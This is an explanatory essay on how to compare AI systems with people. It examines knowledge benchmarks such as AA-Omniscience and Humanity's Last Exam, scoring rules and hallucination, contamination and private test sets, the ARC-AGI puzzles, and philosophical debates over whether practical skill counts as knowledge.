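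To find out whether a doctor or an AI remembers more about infectious diseases, we first have to define the body of facts, for example as everything stated in a particular edition of a textbook. A score of 80% can then mean that the test-taker remembers about 80% of the book, and not just that they correctly answered 80% of the questions we happened to ask.

We can't ask about every fact in the book, so we should ask about a random sample. Examiners who write whatever questions come to mind will tend to choose well-known facts. This would help the AI, because it stores a fact well only if the fact appears many times in its training data. The symptoms of measles appear often enough, but those of a rare parasitic infection may not.

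A random sample also lets us calculate a margin of error. If someone gets 79% of 100 random questions right, their score on the whole book is probably within 8 percentage points of that. With 3,000 questions, the margin falls to about 1.5 points.

The questions should be new to both the AI and the people it is compared with. If the examiner has published them, an AI may have learned the answers in training. It would still be recalling facts, but its score would no longer measure how much of the rest of the book it remembers.

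Neither side should be able to look anything up, or the test would mostly measure how well they search.

The last choice is how to score wrong answers. Suppose the doctor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 35. The AI answers all 100 and gets 65 right. If we count only correct answers, the AI wins by 65 to 60. But anyone who relied on the AI would get 35 wrong answers, with no warning about which ones were wrong. If we subtract a point for each wrong answer, the doctor wins by 55 to 30.

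When an AI states something false as though it were a fact, people call this a hallucination. Scoring rules can encourage it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If wrong answers cost nothing, any guess is worth making. If they cost one point, it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and if they cost half a point, above a third. Both sides therefore need to know the rule before they start. A person who has spent years taking exams with no penalty will guess unless told otherwise, and so will a model whose developers trained it on tests of that kind.

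### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, forbids models to look up answers and penalises wrong ones. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. For example, models have to say how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, in millions of British thermal units (24.8), and which county contained the farm in dispute in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court.

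An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications. It then revised or removed any that were ambiguous, too easy, or more about the source than the subject, such as one about when a software manual was last modified. The models take the test without tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer of 25 to the coal question would be partly correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough.

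The benchmark has three metrics. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number that are partly correct, *a* the number of questions not attempted, and *N* the total, they are:

- **Accuracy:** *c*/*N*, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score:** 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*N*, originally called the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100.
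- **Hallucination rate:** *i*/(*i* + *p* + *a*). Of the questions that the model did not get right, this is the share to which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial one or none.

At launch, the best net score was only 4.8, and just three of the 36 models scored above zero. The published figures for three of the models are enough to work out the rest of this table, approximately:

| Model, November 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
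|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but had a much lower net score, because it guessed far more often. Haiku, a smaller model, answered less than half as many correctly as either of them, but it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at the benchmark's launch because it usually declined to answer instead of guessing.

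Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would get a net score of zero and would have come fourth. They suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would give a model that answers every question and gets half of them right a score of 25 instead of zero.

Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis has used version 1.1 of its test, which still covers 42 topics but has only 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that had become too easy for models, along with 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2025.

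In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led version 1.1, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. From these two figures, we can work out how often it was wrong:

- Wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12%
- Partial or unanswered: 100 − 79 − 12 = 9%
- Hallucination rate: 12/(12 + 9) = 57%

Both published figures are rounded, so the exact hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The entry is also labeled "Default Fallback". If the label refers to the arrangement Fable 5 had, a few of the answers may come from a weaker model.

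The model's 57% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, which were about a fifth of the total. Of the 91 questions to which it gave a definite right or wrong answer, it got 12 wrong, or about 13%. Because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, it can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower rate, 48%, but it gave wrong answers to 31% of the questions on its version of the test.

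The rate is still useful as a measure of how well a model recognises that it doesn't know something, and Fable 5.2 is not very good at this. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at one of its settings both have rates of only 4%. Accuracy measures how much a model knows, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer also needs to know how often the model is wrong when it answers.

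### What AA-Omniscience leaves out

The 42 topics are not a representative sample of human knowledge. Jackson and colleagues chose the six fields partly because they account for 44% of American wages and partly because people who work in them already use language models a lot. They also avoided what they call trivia. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. A farmer in Kenya who knows a great deal about local crops, soils and languages would have little chance to show it.

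Also, the agent chose the questions instead of drawing them at random from a defined body of facts, and its developers tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. The 79% is therefore not an estimate of how much Fable 5.2 remembers of the publications behind the test. The model would probably do better on questions drawn at random from those publications, because they would include easy ones.

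The biggest obstacle to comparing these models with humans is that Artificial Analysis has published no human score. Jackson and colleagues report results only for 36 models, and the current leaderboard also contains only models. The highest score on AA-Omniscience, 79%, does not by itself show that the model knows more than a person.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the other well-known test of expert knowledge, is often used to compare AI with humans. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription written in Palmyrene,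 an ancient Syrian script.

HLE is only partly a test of recall. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and most of those answers have to be worked out rather than recalled. A newer version called HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis now uses in its main index, separates 500 knowledge questions from 500 reasoning questions. The score on the knowledge half is the better measure of recall.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a poor basis for comparing AI with people because its organisers screened out questions that AI models could answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their co-authors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even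 if one model got it right, since that might have been luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI each know the answers to 80 of the same 100 questions, and which ones the AI knows is unrelated to which ones the doctor knows. If the examiner throws out the 80 questions the AI can answer, the doctor will know about 16 of the remaining 20. She will score about 80% and the AI will score zero, although they know the same amount. If the examiner instead throws out the questions the doctor can answer, the AI will score about 80% and the doctor zero.

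GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8%. University of Sydney (2026) says the low scores "were the point". They show that the filter worked, but they don't measure how far the models were behind people.

The filtering didn't use newer models, so the bias against them is weaker. Some bias probably remains, because newer models learn from much of the same text as their predecessors and are likely to have some of the same gaps. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. AA-Omniscience has a milder form of the problem, since it also used models' results to decide which questions to keep.

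### Errors in the answer key

Some of HLE's official answers may be wrong. Reviewers checked whether a question suited the exam, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every detail of the solution. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. One of its examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, and it is probably a solid at room temperature.

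The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimate that about 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health are doubtful, rising to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as doubtful. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the official answer was right. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which nobody else can easily check.

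The organisers recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions from the whole public exam, and discussed any suspected errors with the students and the question writers. They found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. If the dissenting experts are right every time, someone who knew every true answer would score only about 85%, and a model that scored higher would have to be matching some of the exam's incorrect answers.

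### The 90% that nobody seems to have measured

Articles about HLE often give human experts a score of about 90%. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 has the top AI score without tools, 46.9%, and that human experts beat the best AI by more than 40 points. These figures put the experts at 87% or more.

The exam's paper does not support the figure of 90% for experts. Its results table includes only models. The students who solved questions for the audit came closest to taking the exam, but the paper reports the rate of disagreement with the answer key, not their scores. A 90% score would also be surprising, because the audit suggests that experts dispute about 15% of the official answers.

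The figure may have begun as a guess at how well specialists would do on questions in their own fields. Even if the guess is right, it is the score of a team of specialists. One person answering every question, from hummingbird anatomy to Palmyrene, would probably get most of them wrong.

Voss's comparison also has a problem on the AI side, because Opus 4.7 was far from the best AI in November 2026. It is older than Opus 4.8, the weaker model that Fable 5 passed its blocked questions to.

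HLE scores are also easy to mix up in other ways. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says people confuse results on the full exam with results on the questions without images. Its own ranking covers systems that can use tools, so its scores are useful for judging what a system can find out, but much less useful for judging recall.

### Whether a wrong answer means the fact is missing

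A doctor who can't name a disease may never have learned the name, or she may know it but be unable to recall it. Researchers have found several ways a language model can likewise store a fact but fail to state it.

A model's recall of a fact can depend on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented people, such as one stating that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then say who Uriah Hawthorne was. But when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

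"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on the parents of celebrities. GPT-4 could name the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The likely cause is that training adjusts the weights to predict what comes next. A text that gives the name before the description trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the reverse. The models could handle the logic, because they could answer the reverse question when the original sentence was in the prompt.

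Later work supports this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained on their invented biographies. The models could give a person's date of birth but could not name the person from the date and other details, unless the training text had put those details before the name. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, and the models then did much better on reversed questions. The curse therefore results from how models are trained, and developers can reduce it.

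A model's score on a recall test can depend on the direction of the question. A model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, so a test with only one of those questions would give it either full credit for the fact or none. People are uneven in this way too. Most can recite the alphabet fluently but struggle to do it backwards, and a student who learned French words from English ones may be slow to translate French into English. A fair test would include several different questions about the same fact.

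Few tests check the same thing with several related prompts, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows how much difference this can make. It gave models simple tasks in groups of four related prompts. The five best models passed 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single try, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of the groups. Most of the tasks the models failed involved looking at images, so this is not a test of recall. But someone who asks a model only one question about each fact may also overestimate how reliably it knows those facts.

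### Facts that models store but never state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) looks for knowledge that doesn't show in a model's answers at all. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the model ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

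The researchers ranked the answers in two ways. To measure external knowledge, they used the probability the model assigned to producing each answer. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a simple classifier to judge from the activity inside the network whether an answer was correct. If the internal score is higher, they say the model has "hidden knowledge".

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal score was higher by 40% on average. Sometimes a model internally ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, but did not produce a correct answer even once in 1,000 attempts.

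The classifier's only input was the activity inside the network, so the information that separates right answers from wrong ones must be there in some form. But the classifier learned from examples that the researchers had labelled as right or wrong, so it may use information that the model itself cannot. Picking out a correct answer is also easier than producing one.

The gap also exists in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon et al., 2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but often failed to recall them. They failed most often on obscure facts and reversed questions. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled many of the facts they had missed, much as a person might remember a name by thinking about where they heard it.

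People have hidden knowledge too. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of uncommon words, such as "a navigational instrument that measures the angle of the sun or stars above the horizon". Some students felt sure they knew the word but couldn't produce it. More than half the time, they could still give its first letter, and they often knew how many syllables it had. When they heard "sextant", they recognised it.

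The student with "sextant" on the tip of her tongue usually knows it and says so. Models are worse at this. HLE requires a confidence level with each answer, and models were often highly confident when they were wrong. A well-calibrated model would be right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%.

Whether or not we count hidden facts, we have to treat the network and the student the same way. It would be unfair to look inside a network for facts that it never states and then give the student nothing for a word she can't recall but would recognise at once. If the claim is about recall as defined here, neither gets credit for hidden facts. If it is about everything that each has stored, recall tests underestimate both, and nobody knows how much the size of the error differs between them.

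### One person, and everyone

The argument that AI recalls more than any one person depends on the tests being broad. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience so that only an expert in a field would know the answers. If the 42 topics were equal in size, someone who answered every question on one topic and none on the others would score 2.4%. A person would need to master 33 topics to match Fable 5.2's score of 79%.

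This is a calculation, not a measurement. Real people would know some answers outside their fields and miss some inside them. But the gap is so wide that correcting for this would hardly matter, and it is hard to imagine anyone coming close. The best current models very probably do know more published facts in these subjects than any one person, as Hinton claims, but a score of 79% doesn't show that they know hundreds or thousands of times more, as he also claims.

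These results don't show that an AI recalls more than specialists do about their own subjects, and Hinton himself doubted that it does. Researchers could check by giving each topic's questions to specialists in that topic, such as the cardiology questions to cardiologists. They would need more questions than version 1.1 contains, because its average of 71 per topic leaves a margin of error of about 9 points on a score of 79%.

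An AI that failed to answer 21% of 3,000 questions missed about 630 answers that were already in print. Even if some of the official answers are wrong, the AI can't recall everything that people have collectively recorded.

A perfect score would not prove that an AI knows everything that people know, because nobody has a list of all that knowledge from which to draw a random sample. AA-Omniscience takes its questions from publications, so it misses unwritten local knowledge. HLE covers slightly more because it accepted questions based on unpublished research, but each question came from a contributor who believed they knew the answer, so an AI can still do little more than match what people already know. To show that an AI knew something that no person knows, an examiner would have to ask a question that no person could answer, and would then need a way to mark the response without already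 knowing the answer.

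## Testing reasoning apart from recall

A language model that solves a hard problem may only be recalling the solution, because its training text includes much of the web, where people post exam questions with the answers.

In March 2023, the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. It had most likely learned the older solutions in training. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers get into the training data, which makes a test of reasoning partly a test of recall.

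A model can also remember a shortcut or a method instead of the answer. Suppose an exam asks how many two-digit numbers have digits that add up to 9. There are nine (18, 27, 36 and so on up to 90), and a model might have memorised that. It might instead have picked up a shortcut from similar problems, that the answer equals the sum. The shortcut also works for a sum of 7, but it fails for 12, because only seven numbers qualify (39, 48, 57 and so on up to 93). Or the model might have learned to go through the possible first digits one by one, which works every time. Using a learned method on a new problem is reasoning, and it is what schools try to teach.

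### Problems written after training

The simplest precaution is to use questions written after the model was trained. MathArena, a project that Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues described in 2025, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems are published. The researchers tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. They also compared the models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did better than expected on the 2024 exam, which suggests that they had learned some of its answers. The best models still did well on hard competitions from 2025, so they weren't relying on memory alone.

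A new problem may be an old one in different words. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for problems from the 2025 exam and found close matches for several. In one, the task is to find the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and someone had already asked on a question-and-answer site when the first divides the second. A model that had learned the old answer could have repeated it even on the day of the exam.

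### Full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, with six problems worth 7 points each. The organisers keep the problems secret until the contestants open their papers. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100%, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

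Both systems did better on this paper than 659 of the contestants. We can't tell from the result whether they are better than the other seven, who also scored the maximum of 42 points. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. One of the seven may have barely finished the last proof, while an AI might have solved six much harder problems just as easily, or the other way round.

A single perfect human score means the contestants together solved every problem, so no AI could have beaten them as a group. The contestants are also school pupils, so a tie with the best of them doesn't show how the systems compare with professional mathematicians.

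The 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the top university programming contest, had a clearer winner. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). No student team solved the remaining problem, so even their combined solutions covered only 11. Because the AI solved every problem, we can't tell how much better it was, since more problems might have widened the gap or left it at one.

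The usual remedy is a harder test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science questions of GPQA Diamond from its main index because the best models had little room left to improve on them. It also now counts only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The harder subset separates models again, but it would bias a comparison with physicists, just as the filtering of Humanity's Last Exam did.

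### Altered versions of known problems

Another way to detect recall is to change a problem the model has probably seen. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 problems from the hardest level of a public collection and wrote two new versions of each. The original method could still solve the simple version, while the hard version looked similar but needed a different method. For one problem, the simple version changed a digit sum from 9 to 7, and the hard version changed it to 12.

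On the hard versions, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. The models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. This failure is subtler than reciting an old answer, and a test that only changed the numbers would have missed much of it. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are evidence that the hard versions can detect this failure, not that current models still make it.

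But an altered problem may also be harder. Many people who get the digit question right for 9 would get it wrong for 12, even though they hadn't memorised the first answer. To show that a model's score drops because it relied on memory, researchers would have to give people both versions and check that their scores drop less than the model's.

An examiner can even set an impossible problem by accident. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study from Apple, tested models on classic puzzles of increasing size. In one, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Alex Lawsen pointed out that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models had received zero for failing to solve those versions.

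### Private test sets

Models can't learn test questions from the web if the examiners never publish them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the private problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the public problems tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised them. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

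Private questions have since become common. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that tests with private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of its index, the first time they were a majority.

The questions are hard to keep secret, though, because examiners usually have to send them to a company's computers to test its model. Sometimes the company already has them. OpenAI, for example, commissioned the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had to take this on trust.

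The ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, avoids this problem by having entrants hand over their programs, which then run offline on the private questions. The winning score on the private set of its second series, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Entrants couldn't have copied the answers to those questions, so the programs must have become much better at puzzles of this kind.

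Private tests are also harder to check for mistakes, because only the examiners can find them. The questions of Humanity's Last Exam are public, so outsiders can find the wrong answers in its key.

### Separating the questions

Many expert questions require both recall and reasoning. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and AI reasoning, points out that scientific, legal and medical tests measure both the recall and the use of knowledge. A doctor can't deduce that a drug caused a fever without knowing that drugs can cause fevers.

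One can still remove the questions that mostly test recall. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) began with 144 short-answer questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and, after a manual review, discarded those that didn't take several steps of physical reasoning, such as questions about the exponents in little-known theories. That left 99, so nearly a third of these questions were unsuitable as tests of reasoning.

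Sixteen of those 99 questions had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue, for example, depends on the maximum number of loading cycles assumed. The official answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model could reason correctly from 1 million and be marked wrong. Low scores on reasoning tests therefore need to be checked as carefully as high ones.

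HLE-Diamond, the cleaned-up version of the exam, has one half for reasoning and one for knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that models answer without tools and that each half gets its own score. In the combined ranking of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A combined ranking can't show whether a model ranks where it does because of recall or reasoning.

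A model that scored 60% on the reasoning half and 50% on the knowledge half would not necessarily reason better than it remembers, because the reasoning questions might be easier. Comparing the model with a person on both halves would tell us more. If a physicist scored 40% on reasoning and 5% on knowledge, the model would lead her by 20 points in reasoning and 45 in knowledge. No one has published the human scores needed for this comparison.

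### Puzzles that need little knowledge

Examiners can also try to make recall useless by inventing puzzles that depend on almost no facts. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The latest version, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of simple turn-based games that involve no language and no outside knowledge beyond basic ideas, such as that objects persist when they move. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things.

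The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Since people who failed don't count, the baseline is somewhat better than a typical member of the public would do. An AI's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the AI completed 60% of the games.

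The foundation originally used the second-best person on each level as the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it changed this because one unusually lucky run could set the standard. In a game with hidden rules, someone will occasionally stumble on the solution at once. The change was reasonable, but it lowered the standard for AI, which now has to match only a typical successful player instead of one of the best.

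ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so this figure most likely combines the successes of many players, as the same claim about ARC-AGI-2 certainly did. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a blog post, explains that each puzzle went to nine or ten people on average, and that at least two of them solved at least part of it. The writer knew of nobody who had solved all 120 puzzles in the set used to score AI. "Humans score 100%" therefore described the union of many people's successes, but readers could easily have thought it meant that one person could solve every puzzle.

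GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The difference came from the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test:

| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
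| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories so the model could keep using them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to this second harness.

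The title is right that the harness made the difference, but the harness supplied no rules or strategies. It preserved the model's earlier reasoning, which people can remember without any special equipment. If a doctor forgot everything between test results except what she had written in the patient's file, and her diagnoses improved once she could remember the case, we would hardly credit the improvement to somebody else. With its memory preserved, Astra scored almost as well at the lowest effort as at the highest, so the standard harness seems to have tested its note-taking as much as its reasoning. The higher score is probably fairer for a comparison with people, while the lower one is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same software.

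With the memory features, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve such games eventually but to need far more exploration than people. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, also using its developer's memory features, became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The score has now reached its maximum on this test too, so the number of actions will be more informative from now on.

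However, a system can practise puzzles even if it can't look up the answers. ARC Prize publishes some of its games as examples, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on these public games in July 2026. Success on games that a system's designers could study in advance is weaker evidence of reasoning than success on hidden ones. But the hidden games resemble the public ones, so practice on thousands of imitations could still help. Similarly, a person who has done a hundred crosswords is better at the next one, even without remembering any of the earlier answers.

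A puzzle presented as a picture may test visual perception as well as reasoning, so a model may reason well and still answer wrongly because it misread the picture. One of the simple tasks that Kelly and colleagues gave to models was to look at a photograph and count the mugs with no steam rising from them. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks like this than with text.

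The games are also narrow, because the same action always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal. In medicine, by contrast, the same treatment can work on one patient and fail on another, and a doctor may have to decide whether a cure or a comfortable year matters more. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

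Chollet designed these puzzles to fit a theory he set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. Suppose two people speak equally good Spanish, one after 200 hours of lessons and the other after 2,000. They would get the same mark on a language exam, but Chollet would say that the faster learner showed more intelligence, provided she didn't start with an advantage such as fluent Italian.

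For a system that has reached a given level of skill at a task, his measure has roughly this form:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has prepared for. Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it has learned from since. Chollet's measure is an average over a range of tasks.

His main argument is that developers can make a system skilled at a particular task by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by using rules written by experts and searching millions of positions a second. If we had judged its intelligence by its skill at chess, we would have ranked it above every person alive, even though it could not have learned draughts.

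An AI's slowness as a learner might rarely matter if developers have already trained it on nearly everything people want done. A patient who speaks only Spanish is better off with a doctor who took ten years to learn the language than with one who could learn it in a few months but hasn't yet. This argument is weakest when nobody could have prepared. When a new disease appears, no one has the relevant skill yet, so patients are better off with the doctor who learns fastest from the first few cases.

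The choice between these views depends on the claim. Hinton's statement that GPT-4 knows more than any person is about what it has already learned, so how fast it learns doesn't matter. Musk's forecasts about being "smarter" are closer to Chollet's subject. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant evidence for them, but it measures only part of Chollet's formula. Counting actions measures the experience a player gains within a game. It leaves out Astra's training, which included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, as well as the human players' childhoods and whatever evolution built into them. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but calling it the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense would require adding up everything each side had before the first move, and nobody knows how to do that.

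## Testing practical skill

A doctor who has passed every written exam may still be unable to remove an appendix. To say how much she knows, we have to decide whether that inability is a gap in her knowledge, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Whether skill is knowledge of facts

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule or a fact and then applying it. Suppose a surgeon can cut skilfully only if she first thinks of the right rule for cutting. Choosing a rule that suits the patient also takes skill, so she would first need a rule for choosing rules. That choice would require a further rule, and so on without end, so she would never make the first cut. Since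 surgeons do operate, Ryle concluded that intelligent action can't always depend on considering rules or facts beforehand.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use a fact without stopping to consider it. Someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the handle just turns it. If a surgeon uses what she knows in the same way, the regress never starts.

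They also argued that know-how is knowledge of facts. "She knows how to set a wrist" has the same grammar as "she knows where the plaster is", and knowing where the plaster is requires knowing a fact, such as that it is in the second drawer. On their account, knowing how to set a wrist is knowing that a particular method is a way for her to set it.

A student watching the surgeon seems to know this fact too, yet she leaves the wrist crooked. Stanley and Williamson answer that know-how requires grasping the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Their analogy is a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire, and acts differently once he realises that they are his own. Critics reply that it is hard to explain what it means to grasp a fact practically, except that one can act on it, which would bring back Ryle's distinction under another name.

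Stanley and Williamson also separate know-how from ability. A pianist who loses both arms can no longer play, but they hold that she still knows how. On their view, practical skill therefore requires a body or some other equipment as well as know-how.

The sociologist Harry Collins approached the subject by watching scientists work. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser from Canada. The design was in print, but none of the scientists he spoke to had built a working laser from publications alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. Collins calls what they picked up tacit knowledge, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divides it according to why it stays unspoken:

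- **Relational:** People could say it but don't, because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that others need it. The laser builders didn't at first know that the length of certain wires mattered.
- **Somatic:** It depends on how human bodies and brains work, as balancing on a bicycle does. A machine could balance by calculation instead.
- **Collective:** People acquire it by living in a society. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs from city to city.

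Collins thinks collective knowledge is the hardest kind for machines to acquire, because they don't take part in social life. Language models have learned a good deal about human conventions from text, which is some evidence against this view. Relational knowledge should be easier for them, since people could write it down.

If Ryle is right, an AI could hold every written fact about surgery and still know less about surgery than a surgeon, because skill is a separate kind of knowledge that the AI would lack. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the surgeon's advantage is knowledge of facts, but an AI might know every sentence in the textbooks without grasping those facts in a practical way. On either view, an examiner has to watch the AI perform surgery. The dispute matters more for adding up the results, since anyone who sides with Ryle must also decide how to weigh skill against recall.

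### Diagnosis in a simulation

A simulation tests a skill without putting anyone at risk. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients. The system, or a doctor taking the same test, asks questions, orders examinations and then names a disease. This is closer to medical practice than a written exam, which usually supplies all the relevant facts at the start.

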